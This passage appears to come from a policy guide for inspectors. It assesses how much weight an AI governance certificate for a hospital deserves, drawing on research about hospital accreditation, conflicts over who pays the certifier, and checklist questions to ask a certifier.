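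Hackensack Meridian Health's certification process took three weeks, but the network had already been using its own governance framework for four years. Its flagship hospital also had plenty of practice, with 30 other Joint Commission certificates, more than any other hospital in the country, according to the network's *HUMC Becomes First in the Nation* (2023). We can't infer much from its success about how an ordinary hospital would do.

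Becker's Hospital Review named no other holder in its list of Joint Commission news, updated on 4 November 2026. The list isn't a register, so there may have been others by then. CHAI's chief executive said in August that many of its member health systems were preparing to apply.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced that the certificate recognises it as a national leader in the responsible, safe and ethical adoption of AI. No other organisation held one then, so the certificate couldn't have shown who was leading. The announcement lists the areas the Joint Commission reviewed, but no weaknesses.

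### The clinic in Oklahoma

The Joint Commission considered stricter rules on who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but decided against them because small providers would struggle to comply, its chief digital officer, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive. In a small hospital, he said, the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler and sometimes take blood. He imagined a clinic in Oklahoma that needs an ultrasound machine and gets one with AI in it. The clinic could never comply with a rule requiring seven people with seven job titles to approve the machine. His colleague Ken Grubbs said the Joint Commission had also asked organisations how much work the certificate would involve, and made changes in response.

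This argument is good because a rule that only rich hospitals can follow would leave patients elsewhere with no benefit from the scheme, or encourage small hospitals to create committees that never meet. The Australian nursing-home standards suggest that inspectors can apply broad requirements fairly consistently, as long as they discuss the evidence for each one.

The same flexibility applies to which tools count, where it is harder to defend. People had asked Walders whether the AI in a hospital's laundry machines needed to go through governance. "It's up to you," he said, adding that he would leave out the washing machine and probably include the CT scanner. Most people would agree with him on both, but many tools fall between the two, such as software that decides which patients get a reminder call, or a summary feature that appeared in the records system after an update. New York let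 its agencies decide what counted, and the inventory omitted facial recognition software.

The Joint Commission could be flexible about staffing and still require a complete list of the AI tools a hospital uses. A hospital where one person does four jobs can write that list, which will usually be shorter. A reviewer could also ask a nurse what software she has used that day, and trace a tool she mentions instead of one from the list.

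### Do accredited hospitals have better results?

It is too early to measure whether hospitals with an AI certificate use AI more safely. The closest comparison is general hospital accreditation, which researchers have studied for much longer.

In a 2018 BMJ study, Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited American hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected instead. They used the records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over, admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six kinds of surgery. The figures below are from summaries by Healthcare Dive and Crist.

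| | Accredited | Inspected by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

Patients reported slightly better experiences in the state-inspected hospitals. The study found no differences in deaths, readmissions or patient experience between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its competitors.

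Even the small advantages in the table may not be due to accreditation. Ashish Jha, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation (Advisory Board, 2018). The comparison hospitals were also inspected, by the state. The study is therefore evidence that private accreditation adds little to what state inspection achieves, but it can't show what would happen to a hospital that nobody inspected.

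Defending accreditation in a column for the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) counted 170 published analyses, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. He also argued that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, which seems reasonable because better medicine storage may not change how many people die of pneumonia. The count is less persuasive, because researchers and journals may be less interested in publishing studies that found no effect.

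Reviews of the research are mixed but lean towards a benefit. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) found 15 studies that reported better clinical outcomes, five that reported no improvement and none that reported overall harm. Some of the evidence on deaths compared hospitals by how well they met the accreditation standards. Well-run hospitals might both meet the standards and have fewer deaths, even if the standards didn't cause the difference. Alhawajreh, Paterson and Jackson (2023), in *Impact of hospital accreditation on quality improvement in healthcare*, found the evidence inconsistent.

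Studies that follow hospitals over time also have conflicting results. In South Korea, deaths within 30 days from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals gained accreditation, according to *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*. That study compared the same hospitals before and after, so better treatment in general could explain part of the fall. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) used a controlled design and found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital may have risen, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

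The most recent comparison, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026), covers 946 large American hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and 97 accredited by DNV, a rival that visits every year and requires certification under ISO 9001. The study is relevant to AI certificates because ISO 9001 is a quality-management standard, similar in kind to ISO/IEC 42001. Of 24 outcomes, 23 showed no significant difference. Deaths from heart failure were lower in the Joint Commission's hospitals, at 11.1 against 11.7 per cent, but chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold (24 × 0.05 = 1.2). All these hospitals had some accreditation, so the study can't show whether having none would be worse.

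An inspector could reasonably treat hospital accreditation as weak evidence of better care. An AI governance certificate is probably weaker evidence of safe AI use for now, because it is new and has no record of results. This is an inference from hospital accreditation in general.

### When the applicant pays

Organisations pay the Joint Commission for its AI certificate, and the fee depends on their type and size. The Joint Commission is a non-profit, but it still needs income, and a certifier that fails many applicants may lose them to an easier one. American healthcare organisations increasingly have a choice of certifier. URAC, another accreditor, awarded its first AI accreditations to three companies in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). Competition could also make certifiers stricter if patients or insurers knew how the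 certificates differed and cared which one a hospital had.

The people who wrote the standards have a stake in them too. CHAI had about 3,000 member organisations in 2025, including health systems that may apply for the certificate and technology companies that sell to them. It would be hard to write sensible rules for hospital AI without these members, who have most of the experience, but they may be slow to propose a requirement that many of them would fail.

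Similar conflicts affect research on whether accreditation works. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) evaluated Joint Commission accreditation, and several of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission. They used public data that others could check, which lessens the concern.

None of this shows that the Joint Commission has certified a hospital that didn't deserve it. The clearest warning about AI audits comes from New York, where employers choose and pay their own bias auditors. One of these auditors passed tools despite large gaps in the data.

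A certificate's value as evidence depends largely on how many poor applicants the certifier rejects. Suppose 100 hospitals apply, and 60 of them check their AI outputs properly.

| | Lenient certifier | Strict certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that check properly and pass | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Hospitals that don't check properly but pass | 24 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Share of certified hospitals that check properly | 69% | 93% |

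Before seeing a certificate, an inspector would have given any applicant a 60 per cent chance of checking properly. The lenient certificate raises that only to 69 per cent (54 ÷ 78). The two certificates look the same to an inspector, and a public list of holders doesn't help because it leaves out everyone who failed. An inspectorate that wants to rely on a scheme should therefore ask the certifier how many applicants it has refused, and why.

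### Borrowing an expert instead

Inspectorates could avoid the problem of fees by sharing a small unit of publicly funded specialists. The unit could test a product once, even if hundreds of schools use it, and answer inspectors' specific questions. If an inspector suspected that a triage tool was ignoring part of a patient's message, for example, the unit could find out how the practice had connected the tool.

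Such a unit is only useful if inspectors call it. New York's consumer department had technical advisers but did not use them. Requiring inspectors to refer certain cases, such as those where an AI error has seriously harmed someone, might work better than leaving the decision to each inspector.

Joint inspections can bring in experts. Ofsted and the CQC already jointly inspect how local areas support children with special educational needs. A similar team could include somebody from a data protection or medical device regulator for a day, though this would be expensive for a small care home. The specialist should look at the problems the inspectors have found as well as those in her own field.

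The expert can also be someone who does the same kind of work. Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the American College of Radiology is starting a programme to accredit how radiology facilities govern, introduce and monitor AI, with ten pilot sites in 2027. Radiologists should be better than a general reviewer at noticing that a tool misses small fractures. They also have a professional stake in radiology's reputation.

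The CQC, the MHRA and two other British health bodies set up the AI and Digital Regulations Service to explain the rules to developers and to the organisations that adopt their tools. Its advice can help a practice manager find out whether a product counts as a medical device, but the service doesn't judge whether the practice uses the product safely. An inspector therefore shouldn't accept that a practice followed the advice as sufficient evidence of safe use.

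Shared error reports would usefully complement all of these. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). If several hospitals report that a tool drops the last line of a medication list, an inspector elsewhere could check for the same fault. A lack of reports would mean very little, for the same reason that an empty incident log does.

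### Questions to ask about any certificate

An inspector can ask the same things of an AI certificate as of the engineer's report on the hoist.

| Question | What to do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | If the provider or the developer did, ask whether the certifier has ever refused anybody |
| What did the certifier examine? | Separate documents from demonstrations, interviews and tests of the tool's output |
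| Which version, and in which setting? | Compare them with the version and the ward, school or home in front of you |
| What did the certifier find wrong? | Ask to see the full report, then check one of the corrections |
| When does the certificate lapse? | Ask what has changed since the review, including updates to the tool |

The question about setting matters most in large organisations. The Joint Commission has a separate certificate for the responsible use of health data, and when a hospital group applies for it, reviewers may look at only a sample of the group's hospitals (Joint Commission guidance describes the options). A hospital outside the sample could therefore display the certificate without having been reviewed. The AI certificate may work differently, so an inspector should ask whether reviewers visited the hospital and which tools they examined.

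Expiry dates can also give false comfort. The health-data certificate lasts two years (Joint Commission, 2024), but a developer may update an AI tool every few weeks. A governance certificate may remain valid through these changes if the hospital still tests the updates. The inspector can check this by picking the latest update and asking who tested it before staff started using it.

The certifier's report is usually more useful to an inspector than the certificate. Suppose a reviewer reported that a hospital had no way to tell night staff about changes to its sepsis alert, and the hospital now puts a notice on the login screen. An inspector can look at the screen and ask a night nurse what the last notice was about. If the hospital has kept only the certificate, she can ask the certifier for the report, with the hospital's permission. A refusal is a reason to give the certificate less weight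 and spend more time checking practice on the ward.
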